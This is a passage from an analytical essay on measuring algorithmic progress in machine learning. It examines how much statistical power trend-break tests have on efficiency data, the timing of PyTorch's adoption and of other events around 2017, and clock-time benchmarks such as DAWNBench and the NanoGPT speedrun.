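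They also argue that many newer methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. If so, a tool such as FlashAttention might contribute to measured algorithmic progress mostly by letting laboratories use more compute with methods that already scale well. The value of better data may also depend on scale. Careful filtering helps small models, which have little capacity to waste, but Patel and Han expect it to matter less for large ones. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes harmful with enough compute.

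Ho takes both explanations seriously but isn't sure that either fits the numbers. He thinks better data is the more likely reason that models improved over the year before his post, when training compute grew little. But some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress.

Training on another model's output, called distillation when a small model learns from a larger one, can also distort the compute figures. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, according to Ho. That count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which makes the result look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. If many laboratories took up distillation within a year or two, a series that counted compute this way could show a large step.

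The choice of dataset can also produce a false break. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile, a large and varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. They think this is probably because much of the Pile is little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A yearly series built from these datasets would show efficiency falling when the Pile came out and recovering quickly afterwards, even if the data had kept improving for other purposes.

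## How large a break would have to be before these data showed it

The biases described so far could distort an estimate even with thousands of models. With a few hundred, ordinary scatter is a problem too. Ho and colleagues call their test for a change of rate under-powered but don't say how large a change it could have detected. Their published intervals allow a rough estimate.

### Estimating two slopes instead of one

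The simplest model of a trend break is a line with one bend:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ) + noise

Here y is the base-2 logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, t is time in years and τ is the date of the break. Efficiency grows by b doublings a year before τ and by b + d afterwards. A test detects a break if the estimate of d is further from zero than chance would explain.

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. Suppose there are n measurements, spread evenly over T years, with independent noise of standard deviation s. If the break comes at a fraction p of the way through the period, then

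standard error of d = s × √3 / (T × √n × (p × (1 − p))^1.5).

For a single straight line through the same data, the standard error of the slope is s × √12 / (T × √n). The standard error of the change in slope at a break is larger by a factor of 0.5 / (p × (1 − p))^1.5, which depends only on where the break falls. This factor is 4 for a break in the middle of the period and about 18.5 for one nine-tenths of the way through.

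The factor of 4 comes from splitting the series, which leaves each half with half the measurements over half the time. The variance of a slope (the square of its standard error) is proportional to 1 / (n × T²), where n is the number of measurements and T is the time they span, so each half's slope has eight times the variance of the full-period slope. The variance of the difference between the two slopes is the sum of their variances, or sixteen times that of the full-period slope, so its standard error is 4 times as large.

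The formula assumes that the line changes slope without jumping. Allowing for a jump as well requires fitting two separate lines, and the ratio becomes √(1/p³ + 1/(1 − p)³).

| Position of the break | Release near that point in 2012–2023 data | Ratio, bend only | Ratio, level shift allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | cuDNN (2014) | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | PyTorch (slightly earlier) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | DeepSpeed (2020) | 5.2 | 6.3 |
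| 0.9 | FlashAttention (2022) | 18.5 | 31.6 |

If a break comes at mid-period, allowing for a level shift doesn't change how large the change in slope must be for these data to show it. If the break comes near the end, the change in slope must be much larger, because a short run of good results could come from either a jump or a steeper slope.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The minimum detectable change is the true change that would produce a significant estimate 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

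### Applying this to the published estimates

Ho and colleagues' first estimate is a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 1.43 doublings a year (0.84 to 2.67). A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.47 doublings a year. The standard error of a change at mid-period is four times that, or 1.9, so the minimum detectable change is about 5.2 doublings a year.

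To be detectable in these data, a break would have to raise the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.43 to about 6.7 doublings a year, a doubling time of 1.8 months. The compute needed for a given result would then fall about 100-fold a year, instead of less than threefold. For a break near the release of FlashAttention, the minimum detectable change in the rate is 24 doublings a year.

If the rate doubled, from 1.43 to 2.86, this test would detect the change about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 13 times as many independent models over the same period. A longer period would help more, because it would add models and also make slopes easier to measure. If models kept arriving at the same pace, a series about 2.4 times as long would be enough, provided the break was still in the middle.

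Even that is generous, because it treats 1.43 doublings a year as the rate before the break. If 1.43 is the average over the whole period, a doubling of the rate at mid-period means a rise from 0.95 to 1.9, and the analyst would need about 30 times as many models to detect it. If algorithms never got worse, the largest mid-period acceleration that fits this average is from zero to 2.9 doublings a year, and the test would miss even that about two times out of three.

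These illustrative figures assume that the models are evenly spread and independent, that the noise is constant, and that the analyst knows the date of the break. The table gives the same calculation for other published intervals, including Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for image classification.

| Estimate | Doubling time (interval) in months | Standard error, doublings per year | Minimum detectable change at mid-period | Increase in models needed to find a doubling of the rate |
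|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, first version | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3, 95%) | 0.47 | 5.2 | 13× |
| Same, all models, with correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8, 95%) | 0.83 | 9.3 | 40× |
| Language, NeurIPS version, preferred model | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3, 90%) | 0.78 | 8.8 | 20× |
| Language, NeurIPS version, combined models | About 8 (2 to 22, 90%) | 1.66 | 18.6 | 150× |
| Images, Erdil and Besiroglu | 8.95 (3.55 to 25.40, 95%) | 0.74 | 8.3 | 38× |

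The combined-models row is probably too pessimistic, because an analyst who used one form of the model throughout would avoid some of the disagreement between forms. (The text of the NeurIPS version calls a very similar range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, a 95% interval, which gives the same standard error.)

The intervals are also lopsided when converted to doublings a year. The top row's interval extends 1.24 above the central estimate but only 0.59 below it. If we use only the narrower side, the minimum detectable change falls from 5.2 to 3.4, which would still more than triple the rate.

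### A more favourable calculation

The weakest assumption is that all the uncertainty about the rate comes from separate noise in each model. Some of it comes from the scaling exponents. An error in the data exponent shifts the estimated rates before and after the break in the same direction, so part of the error cancels when we take the difference. It wouldn't cancel completely, because compute growth changed in 2018 and 2019.

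The scatter of the language models around the fitted line sets a lower limit on the size of a detectable break. When Ho and colleagues checked their preferred model on held-out results, its mean squared error was 0.0486, so a typical prediction misses the loss by 0.22, or about 25% in perplexity. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so a typical result is off by roughly two years of progress, or three doublings.

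About 180 models remain after limiting each paper to three. Spread over 11 years with this much scatter, they would give a standard error of 0.07 for a single slope, compared with the 0.47 implied by the published interval. With the smaller error, the minimum detectable change would be 0.8 doublings a year.

Two features of the data make 0.8 too optimistic. One is that models from the same paper tend to miss the fitted line in the same direction. In an appendix that models this directly, Ho and colleagues find a correlation of about 0.45. A group of m models from the same date, with correlation ρ, is worth

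m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Three models from one paper are worth 1.6. The 14 that Ho and colleagues first collected from the paper on OPT, Meta's family of language models, are worth 2.0, and no paper could be worth more than 2.2 however many models it reported. Allowing for three models per paper raises the minimum detectable change from 0.8 to 1.1.

The other is the shortage of early models. The transformer and the switch to smaller tokens are good reasons to allow for a level shift. If the analyst does so and 15% of the models date from before 2017, the minimum detectable change rises by another 50%, to about 1.6 doublings a year.

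On favourable assumptions, the rate of progress would have to roughly double before these data reliably showed the change, and on unfavourable ones it would have to more than quadruple. For comparison, a fall in the doubling time from 36 months to 6 is a change of 1.7 doublings a year. The pronounced difference at the start of 2017 could therefore be real or chance, depending on how much of the uncertainty cancels.

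### Why the record-holders look more precise

Hernandez and Brown's six record-holders lie much closer to a straight line. If we fit a line with a bend at the start of 2017, the estimated change in the rate is −0.03 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.27. Six points are too few to estimate the noise well, so the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.9 to 0.8. The minimum detectable change is about 1.1 doublings a year, more than the average rate of 0.76.

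This test looks better than most of those in the table, but the standard formula assumes independent errors, and the errors in successive records aren't independent. A record can only improve, so one unusually good network keeps every weaker network that follows out of the series. This makes the series smoother than the research behind it. The series also leaves out ten of the 16 networks that Hernandez and Brown measured, so it doesn't show how widely results varied in a given year.

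### When the date of the break is unknown

So far the analyst has known when the break happened. The usual test in that case is the Chow test, which fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the chosen date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would explain. If only one coefficient can change, the 5% threshold for the test statistic in a large sample is 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

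That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. The Quandt–Andrews test is for an analyst who doesn't know the date. It calculates the same statistic at every date in the middle part of the series and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics is often high by luck, so the threshold has to be higher too. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these values for a 5% test, based on 100,000 simulations:

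| Dates searched | One coefficient can change | Two coefficients can change |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 40% of the series | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The midpoint value differs slightly from 3.84 because it comes from simulation. With the common choice of searching the middle 70%, an estimate has to be 2.95 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which raises the minimum detectable change for the language data from 5.2 to about 7.1 doublings a year.

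Searching across dates probably raises the threshold a little less here than these figures imply. They apply to coefficients on variables without a trend. A bend in a trend is gradual, so tests at neighbouring dates give almost the same answer. An approximation that accounts for this puts the threshold for the middle 70% at about 6.4 and the minimum detectable change at about 6.3.

Ho and colleagues tried five cutoffs. Under the same approximation, the chance of at least one false alarm among them is at most about 11%, compared with 23% if the tests were independent.

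Anyone can look up release dates without seeing the efficiency data, so an analyst who had decided in advance to test only PyTorch could use the ordinary significance threshold. But with a dozen candidate releases and a simple correction for the number of tests, each estimate has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, which is nearly as strict as the threshold when the break date is unknown. Adoption is also slow, so the release date may not be the right date to test.

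A series could also have several breaks. The Bai–Perron method finds the break dates that leave the smallest errors, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify it. However, more breaks leave less data for estimating the slope between them. If two breaks divide the language data into thirds, the standard error of the change in slope from one third to the next is 7.3 times that of a single slope fitted to all the data, and the minimum detectable change is 9.6 doublings a year even when the dates are known.

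These thresholds depend on assumptions about the noise. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's values work poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the noise varies in size. Both are likely in data on language models, because training compute stays close to its recent level and early results may scatter more than later ones. They recommend a "wild bootstrap", which generates many artificial series without a break by randomly rescaling the errors from the original fit. This keeps noisy periods noisy and shows how often the test finds a break that isn't there. They studied time series in which each value depends on earlier ones, so their results may not transfer exactly to a collection of published models. The method would still be sensible to add to any repeat of the 2017 test.

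### A detection test on simulated data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* approaches the question from the other end, by simulating an acceleration and checking how soon a method finds it. The method works on the paper's combined capability score. The score for benchmark b by model m is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting this equation to all the available scores puts models on one scale, even if they took different tests.

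In the simulations, capability rises in a straight line and then accelerates at a set date, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. One example has 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method is given only scores between 5% and 95%. It estimates the capabilities, then fits a line with one bend to the leading models, estimating the date of the bend as well. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a set ratio.

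With moderate noise, a twofold acceleration was detected within two to three months when every model accelerated. In a narrower scenario, only some models accelerated (25% in the main text, 10% in the appendix). Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did.

The formula for the standard error of d explains much of this speed. In the ten-year example, capability rises by 0.35 units a year and each model has noise of 0.05 units, or about seven weeks of progress. In the language data, even on the favourable calculation, each result is off by about two years of progress. With the example's numbers and a break after seven years, the formula gives a detection time of about two and a half months for a twofold acceleration. The close match is partly luck, because the real method also estimates each model's capability and focuses on the leading models.

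The effect of noise also fits the formula. Shortly after a break, detection time should be proportional to the noise to the power two-thirds, so eight times as much noise should make detection take four times as long. In the simulations, it took 4.1 times as long.

By the same reasoning, the method should detect an eightfold acceleration nearly four times sooner than a twofold one, but in the simulations the difference was small. This suggests that the method often reports a break for reasons other than the acceleration. It compares two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty, and a slope based on a few months of data can easily be twice the earlier one by chance.

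The false alarms support this explanation. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If there were a one-in-five chance that progress really accelerated in some period, and the method never missed a real case, only about 40% of its alarms would be real at that average rate. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations to investigate further, and suggests that more principled statistical tests would make it more reliable.

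The method places a bend in April 2024 when applied to real scores from 2023 onwards. The capability of leading models rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the paper's threshold of 2. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. The result is only suggestive on its own, given how often the method finds an acceleration in data without one. According to the paper, a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, also seems to have started growing faster in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75.

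### Why capability is easier to test than efficiency

The capability score needs only benchmark results, which exist for many models. To estimate algorithmic efficiency, an analyst also needs each model's training compute and has to know how much capability an increase in compute would have produced without better algorithms. The paper assumes that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from families of models that share a training recipe, and has enough data for only three, all from Meta. Their values of k range from 0.12 to 0.20. If b rises by 0.3 a year, efficiency grows by 3.6 doublings a year with the lowest value and 2.2 with the highest. The paper's own estimates of efficiency are correspondingly uncertain.

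Like a wrong scaling exponent, an error in k can look like a change in algorithmic progress when compute growth changes. The capability score avoids this problem because it doesn't separate algorithms from compute. For the same reason, a break in the score can't show that algorithms caused it, since faster compute growth would also produce one.

Comparisons over short periods are especially misleading for efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The paper warns that a careless analyst could treat this as a fivefold gain in one month. Over a year, that rate would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

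## Release dates, adoption and events that coincide

Few researchers use a new tool on the day it comes out. They finish their current projects, learn the tool, start something new with it and publish the results months later. The release date may therefore be too early to use as the break date, even though testing one date chosen in advance takes less evidence than searching a whole series.

New chips also take time to reach people. NVIDIA (2017) launched Volta, its first chip design with tensor cores, on 10 May 2017. The first Volta chips available to users went to 15 research institutions that July, according to *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild* (Feldman, 2017). Some software reaches most users only when a framework includes it. FlashAttention dates from 2022, but PyTorch's review of 2024 lists support for FlashAttention-2 among that year's new features.

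### How quickly researchers took up PyTorch

PyTorch's adoption is the best documented of the candidate releases. The fullest count is in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*. Its author, Horace He, searched papers from major machine learning conferences for mentions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The table combines his figures for five conferences (CVPR, NAACL, ACL, ICLR and ICML). The other rows come from a post by PyTorch's developers on the first anniversary of its release, O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* and KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020).

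| Papers counted | PyTorch | TensorFlow | PyTorch's share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR 2018, made in autumn 2017 | 87 | 228 | 28% | PyTorch |
| Preprints in one month, around the start of 2018 | 72 | 273 | 21% | PyTorch |
| Five conferences, 2018 | 167 | 278 | 38% | The Gradient |
| Preprints, January to June 2019 | About 1,800 | About 1,800 | About 50% | O'Reilly |
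| Five conferences, 2019 | 588 | 285 | 67% | The Gradient |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 166 | 74 | 69% | KDnuggets |

*PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2023* (O'Connor, 2021) charts a longer series, in which PyTorch's share of the combined PyTorch and TensorFlow count grows from about 7% to almost 80% within a few years. In most of these counts, PyTorch passed 50% about two years after its release.

The counts measure mentions, which are only a rough guide to use. O'Reilly counted a preprint that named both frameworks once for each, which pulls the share towards 50%. Horace He left out such papers, along with every paper that had an author at Google or Facebook. Leaving out Google matters because its researchers designed three of the six record-holding image networks, and most of the transformer's inventors worked there. The laboratories behind the most efficient models may have adopted tools on a very different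 schedule from the average conference author. OpenAI, for example, standardised on PyTorch only in 2020, while DeepMind chose TensorFlow in 2016 and announced in 2020 that it was using JAX.

The shares also overstate how much changed for each researcher. Someone who moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch already had automatic gradients and fast GPU routines. They mainly gained convenience, such as being able to pause a model halfway through and inspect it like any other Python program. Even that was not entirely new. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, credit older frameworks such as Chainer and Torch with the same style of programming, though those were either slower or used a less expressive language.

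### How gradual adoption hides a break

Suppose a tool raises its users' rate of progress from one doubling of efficiency a year to two. Researchers adopt it at a steady pace over four years, and the field's rate is the average over users and non-users. The second-to-last column adds a one-year delay between using the tool and publishing the result.

| Year after release | Average share using the tool | Doublings that year | Total doublings so far | Doublings that year, with publication lag | Total if everyone had switched at once |
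|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 1.375 | 2.500 | 1.125 | 4 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 1.625 | 4.125 | 1.375 | 6 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 1.875 | 6.000 | 1.625 | 8 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.000 | 8.000 | 1.875 | 10 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.000 | 10.000 | 2.000 | 12 |

Over the first three years after the release, an analyst would measure an average of 1.375 doublings a year, a rise of 38% instead of 100%, or only 17% with the publication lag. From year 4 on, the totals without the lag match those of a sharp break two years after the release. With the lag, the matching break comes three years after the release. The release date is therefore the wrong place to put the break, even in this invented case where the tool has a very large effect.

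(Shares of published papers already include the publication lag, so one shouldn't add it again when using the PyTorch counts.)

This bears on the marked difference that Ho and colleagues found at the start of 2017. The date fits PyTorch's release almost perfectly, which might look like evidence that PyTorch caused it. But almost nobody had published with PyTorch by then. Suppose PyTorch doubled the rate for its users from one doubling a year to two, and that its share was 10% in 2017, 38% in 2018, 67% in 2019, 75% in 2020 and 80% from then on. (The first figure and the last two are guesses guided by O'Connor's range.) With one measurement a year from 2012 to 2023 and no noise, separate lines before and after each cutoff would show these increases in doublings per year:

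- 2016 cutoff: 0.59
- 2017 cutoff: 0.67
- 2018 cutoff: 0.73
- 2019 cutoff: 0.74
- 2020 cutoff: 0.71

A PyTorch effect should therefore look slightly larger at each of the three later cutoffs than at 2017. Ho and colleagues found mostly marginal differences at those cutoffs, so their result fits PyTorch's release date but not its adoption.

PyTorch may also have taken longer to affect a FLOP series than to be adopted. According to Paszke and colleagues, its developers were willing to give up 10% of speed to make it much simpler to use. Most of any gain would therefore have come only after researchers used it to find better methods.

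### What else happened around 2017

PyTorch arrived within a few months of several other releases, including TensorFlow 1.0 and Nvidia's V100 chip. *Announcing TensorFlow 1.0* (Sandjideh, 2017) describes that version as faster than its predecessors. Google had already made TensorFlow's code public a full year before *Celebrating TensorFlow’s First Year* (Stone, 2016), so an analyst could reasonably date TensorFlow to November 2015 or to February 2017. According to *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (Feldman, 2017), the V100, the first Volta chip, could do 120 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, compared with 15 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

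| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | First public release of PyTorch | Paszke and colleagues |
| 15 February 2017 | TensorFlow 1.0 | Sandjideh |
| 10 May 2017 | Launch of Volta | NVIDIA |
| 2017, commonly given as June | Preprint introducing the transformer | Ho and colleagues, for the year |
| July 2017 | First V100 chips reach researchers | Feldman |
| Throughout | Machine learning preprints grow by about 47% a year (average for 2009 to 2018) | Calculated from Dean |
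| Throughout | Private investment in AI start-ups grows by about 34% a year (average for 2012 to 2018) | Calculated from Hernandez and Brown |

The last two rows show that the number of papers and the money behind them grew a great deal while the tools were spreading. Because they are long-run averages, they don't show whether growth was unusually fast in 2017. Growth continued afterwards. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* found that AI journal publications increased by 34.5% from 2019 to 2020.

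A single series of efficiency measurements can't show how much each of these events contributed. If the effects of PyTorch, the transformer, tensor cores and extra researchers add together, subtracting the yearly rate of progress before 2017 from the later rate gives an estimate of only their sum. The series would look the same whether PyTorch added 0.5 to the rate and the transformer added nothing, or the reverse.

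An analyst could in principle use models published between the events to separate their effects, but the roughly 180 usable language models cover eleven years, so on average about one would fall in the month between PyTorch's release and TensorFlow 1.0. Replacing the release dates with adoption curves makes the timing more realistic but hardly helps separate the causes, because PyTorch, transformers and Volta chips all rose from almost no use over the next few years.

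The effects of the transformer and PyTorch may not be separable even in theory, because some gains may have needed both a new architecture and an easy way to modify it. The code released with the transformer used TensorFlow, so the invention didn't depend on PyTorch, but PyTorch may have helped other researchers build on it.

### If progress would otherwise have slowed

The comparison so far assumes that progress would have continued at a constant rate without new tools, but it would have slowed if ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. When the number of researchers rises but the growth rate stays the same, as with chip density, productivity has fallen by the same factor.

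A crude version of this calculation is possible for machine learning. At Dean's average rate, preprints grew about tenfold between 2012 and 2018, while Hernandez and Brown's image series shows no clear acceleration. If preprints measured research effort, research productivity would have fallen by about 90% in those six years. The true fall is surely smaller, because posting preprints became more common and most papers don't try to make training more efficient. But a substantial fall is plausible, and it would have slowed progress unless something offset it.

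Suppose each researcher's productivity would fall 20% a year without new tools, while the number of researchers grows 15% a year. The rate of progress would then fall 8% a year, from 1.5 doublings a year to 0.91 after six years. Now suppose better tools make each researcher 8.7% more productive every year, which is just enough to keep the rate at 1.5. By the end of the sixth year, efficiency is about three times what it would have been without the tools, but a test for a trend break finds nothing because the rate of progress hasn't changed.

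The cancellation has to be fairly exact to keep the line straight, though. Steady small improvements could achieve that, but one large release would not. In the same example, the rate would fall to 1.17 after three years without new tools, and a release that suddenly restored it to 1.5 would bend the line upwards. An unbroken trend is therefore evidence against a single large and sudden effect. It is much weaker evidence against an effect from many small tools, or from one large tool that spread slowly.

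Sceptics can fairly object that this makes the tooling hypothesis very hard to refute. Supporters can credit the tool if progress speeds up after a release, say it prevented a slowdown if the pace stays the same, and say progress would have slowed more without it if progress slows. Because the hypothesis can be made to fit every possible result, none of these results supports it.

I think the objection is right about the argument as people usually make it, but the hypothesis can be made testable. Its defenders would have to state the expected slowdown in advance and estimate it from something other than the efficiency series, such as how many researcher-hours or trial runs each improvement took before the release. They could then predict that the number of hours or runs per improvement would rise more slowly for people who adopted the tool than for those who didn't. If it rose equally fast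 for both groups, the tool probably wasn't holding back a slowdown, unless its benefits had spread to non-users.

### Designs that could separate a tool from other causes

Comparing groups that adopted a tool at different times would help separate the tool's effect from the effects of events that coincided with its release, because anything that affected all the groups equally would cancel out. The estimate is the change in the rate of progress among early adopters minus the change among late adopters over the same period.

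Counts by He show the necessary differences in adoption. Between 2018 and 2019, PyTorch's share rose from 26% to 76% at NAACL, a language conference, but only from 37% to 57% at ICML, a general machine learning conference. If PyTorch raised its users' rate of progress from one doubling a year to two, the average rate would have risen by 0.50 doublings a year among language researchers and by 0.20 among general researchers. The difference of 0.30 is far too small to detect with the existing language-model data. It would also be hard to interpret, because transformers were spreading through language research at about the same time.

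Comparing people within one subfield would avoid that problem. O'Connor reports that, of the authors who used TensorFlow in 2018 and published with either framework in both years, 55% moved to PyTorch in 2019. A study could follow authors who switched and authors who stayed, and measure the efficiency of their models before and after. But researchers chose whether to switch, and if the most ambitious ones switched first, they might have improved faster anyway. Laboratory-wide decisions such as OpenAI's in 2020 reduce this problem somewhat, because they also move people who wouldn't have chosen to switch, but a handful of such decisions is a very small sample.

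Spillovers are a harder problem. Researchers publish their methods, so a TensorFlow user can copy an idea that a PyTorch user found. Both groups then speed up, and the comparison understates the tool's effect. The Gradient also notes that PyTorch's popularity made published code easier to find and reuse, so the benefit to each user depended on how many others had adopted it. A comparison between individuals would miss the part of the benefit that everyone shared.

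A check that takes less work is to run the same test at placebo dates, when no tool came out, and see how often an equally large difference appears. To stand out at the 5% level, a release date must show the largest difference among at least 20 dates. With Ho and colleagues' five cutoffs, 2017 would have had a one-in-five chance of showing the largest difference by luck, even if someone had picked it in advance. Adding monthly dates wouldn't help much, because tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data. Dates without a release nearby are also scarce, since nearly every year from 2014 to 2023 had at least one candidate release. Running the test on a control series from a field whose researchers didn't use the tool might work better.

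The most direct design would be an experiment that randomly assigns researchers to work with either Theano or a current framework and gives them the same time, dataset and number of FLOP for trial runs. The outcome would be the amount of compute their best method needs to reach a fixed target. Retraining old networks with modern code, by contrast, measures the methods but not how long people took to find them. Ho and colleagues also recommend experiments to measure the gains from particular innovations.

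Today's researchers would be imperfect subjects for such an experiment because they know which ideas eventually worked, and most have far more practice with PyTorch than with Theano. Beginners trained on one tool or the other would allow a fairer comparison, but they would be less like the people who advance the field. An experiment lasting a few weeks would also show only whether the tool helps at first, which isn't enough to distinguish a trend break from a level shift.

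A smaller experiment could test ideas that the tools made hard to pursue. The Gradient cites a finding that existing GPU versions of capsule networks ran about a hundred times slower than an optimal implementation. Researchers could write a fast version and measure how many FLOP the networks need to reach a standard accuracy. If the networks proved efficient, this would show that the available tools had held back at least one useful method. If not, slow software probably did little to slow the field's progress in this case.

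A brief search found no published study that uses staggered adoption to measure a framework's effect on algorithmic efficiency, though one may exist.

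## Progress measured in seconds and dollars

A clock-time series records the seconds or dollars a training run needs to reach a fixed target. It captures gains from better algorithms and from faster libraries and compilers. A FLOP count omits the library and compiler gains because they raise utilisation without changing the number of operations. Unfortunately, a clock-time series also includes the effects of newer chips, more chips, and any tuning that only helps with that particular target.

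### DAWNBench and MLPerf

DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that took entries until March 2020, ranked teams by how quickly and cheaply they could train an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. This is almost the same as the harder target that Hernandez and Brown checked.

| Entry | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries | One machine with several GPUs | 10 days 10 h 42 min | $1,112.64 |
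| fast.ai, April 2018 | 8 V100s | 3.27 hours | About $25 |
| Fastest entry, spring 2018 | Half of a Google TPU v2 pod | 30 minutes | — |
| fast.ai and DIUx, August 2018 | 128 V100s | 18 minutes | $40 |

Later entries took less than three minutes, a speed-up of more than 5,000-fold on the original time. Much of that came from using more hardware. On the DAWNBench results page, the organisers attribute the first 477-fold speed-up to "a range of hardware, framework, and algorithmic changes", but don't say how much each contributed.

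Two entries from fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, make it possible to partly separate the effect of more hardware from that of better methods. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) describes the group's April entry, and Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server* gives the exact time and the number of chips. By August the group was using 16 times as many chips and finished in one-eleventh of the time. NVIDIA (2018) put the total cost of that run at $40. Total chip time rose from 26 hours to 38, so the run became faster but more expensive, even though the team had also found a better training recipe in between.

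*Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018) credits both tools and methods. NVIDIA's NCCL library, which PyTorch used to combine results from different chips, made the large cluster practical. The team also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to squares when making predictions.

Teams could also tune their entries to the accuracy target. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) found that a learning rate schedule that reaches 91% or 92% accuracy quickly can stop a model from ever going higher. But the tuning did little harm on other tasks. An optimised model did 1.87% worse than an ordinary one on a hard bird-recognition task and about equally well on two easier ones.

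MLPerf Training, the industry benchmark that succeeded DAWNBench, measures software gains more cleanly. In its closed division, all entrants train the same model. If a company enters the same number of the same chips in two rounds, and the test hasn't changed, any speed-up comes almost entirely from software. For example, if 64 chips take 20 minutes in one round and 16 minutes in the next, software has made training 1.25 times as fast. If the company instead enters 128 newer chips and finishes in five minutes, the times alone don't show how much of the fourfold speed-up came from software and how much from hardware. Even a comparison on identical hardware would reveal little about algorithms, because the rules allow almost no changes to them.

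### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The hardware and data are fixed, but contestants can change almost anything else, including the algorithms and software. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) keep a public log of the records, with dates and code, in *Modded-NanoGPT*.

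The table covers the first 41 records and groups consecutive records of the same kind. "Method" means a change to the optimiser, the architecture or the training settings. "Tool" means new software from outside the contest. "Engineering" means faster code that contestants wrote themselves, and "mixed" means engineering combined with changes of method.

| Records | Date | Minutes | Main change | Group |
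|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Baseline | — |
| 2–5 | 6 June to 14 October | 15.2 | Learning rate, Muon optimiser, newer architecture | Method |
| 6 | 18 October | 13.1 | Sharing Muon's work among chips | Engineering |
| 7 | 18 October | 12.0 | PyTorch 2.5.0 | Tool |
| 8–9 | 3 to 6 November | 8.2 | Separate output layer, skip connections | Method |
| 10 | 8 November | 7.8 | 16-bit activations | Precision |
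| 11 | 10 November | 7.2 | More skip connections, higher learning rate | Method |
| 12 | 19 November | 5.03 | FlexAttention with a longer context | Tool |
| 13–14 | 24 November to 4 December | 4.41 | Attention window schedule, value embeddings | Method |
| 15 | 8 December | 3.95 | Value embeddings and faster code | Mixed |
| 16–18 | 10 December to 4 January 2025 | 3.4 | Attention and embedding changes | Method |
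| 19–20 | 13 to 16 January | 2.992 | 8-bit output layer, attention changes, batched Muon | Mixed |
| 21 | 26 January | 2.933 | Smaller batches | Method |
| 22–24 | 24 to 30 May | 2.966 | Faster communication between chips | Engineering |
| 25 | 13 July | 2.896 | Development version of PyTorch 2.9 | Tool |
| 26 | 13 July | 2.863 | Starting batches at document boundaries | Method |
| 27 | 18 July | 2.817 | Custom matrix routine | Engineering |
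| 28 | 23 August | 2.812 | Attention gate | Method |
| 29 | 3 September | 2.731 | FlashAttention-3, new attention schedule | Tool |
| 30–31 | 5 to 10 September | 2.656 | Removing a layer, adjusting position encoding | Method |
| 32–33 | 11 to 15 September | 2.565 | Distributed training, data loading, gating | Mixed |
| 34–35 | 18 to 21 September | 2.527 | Mixing in the previous token, removing a layer | Method |
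| 36 | 23 September | 2.495 | Muon sizing, shared communication | Mixed |
| 37 | 27 September | 2.483 | 16-bit loss calculation | Precision |
| 38–39 | 29 to 30 September | 2.447 | Better Muon calculation, rarer updates | Method |
| 40 | 4 October | 2.358 | Architecture, tuning and memory layout | Mixed |
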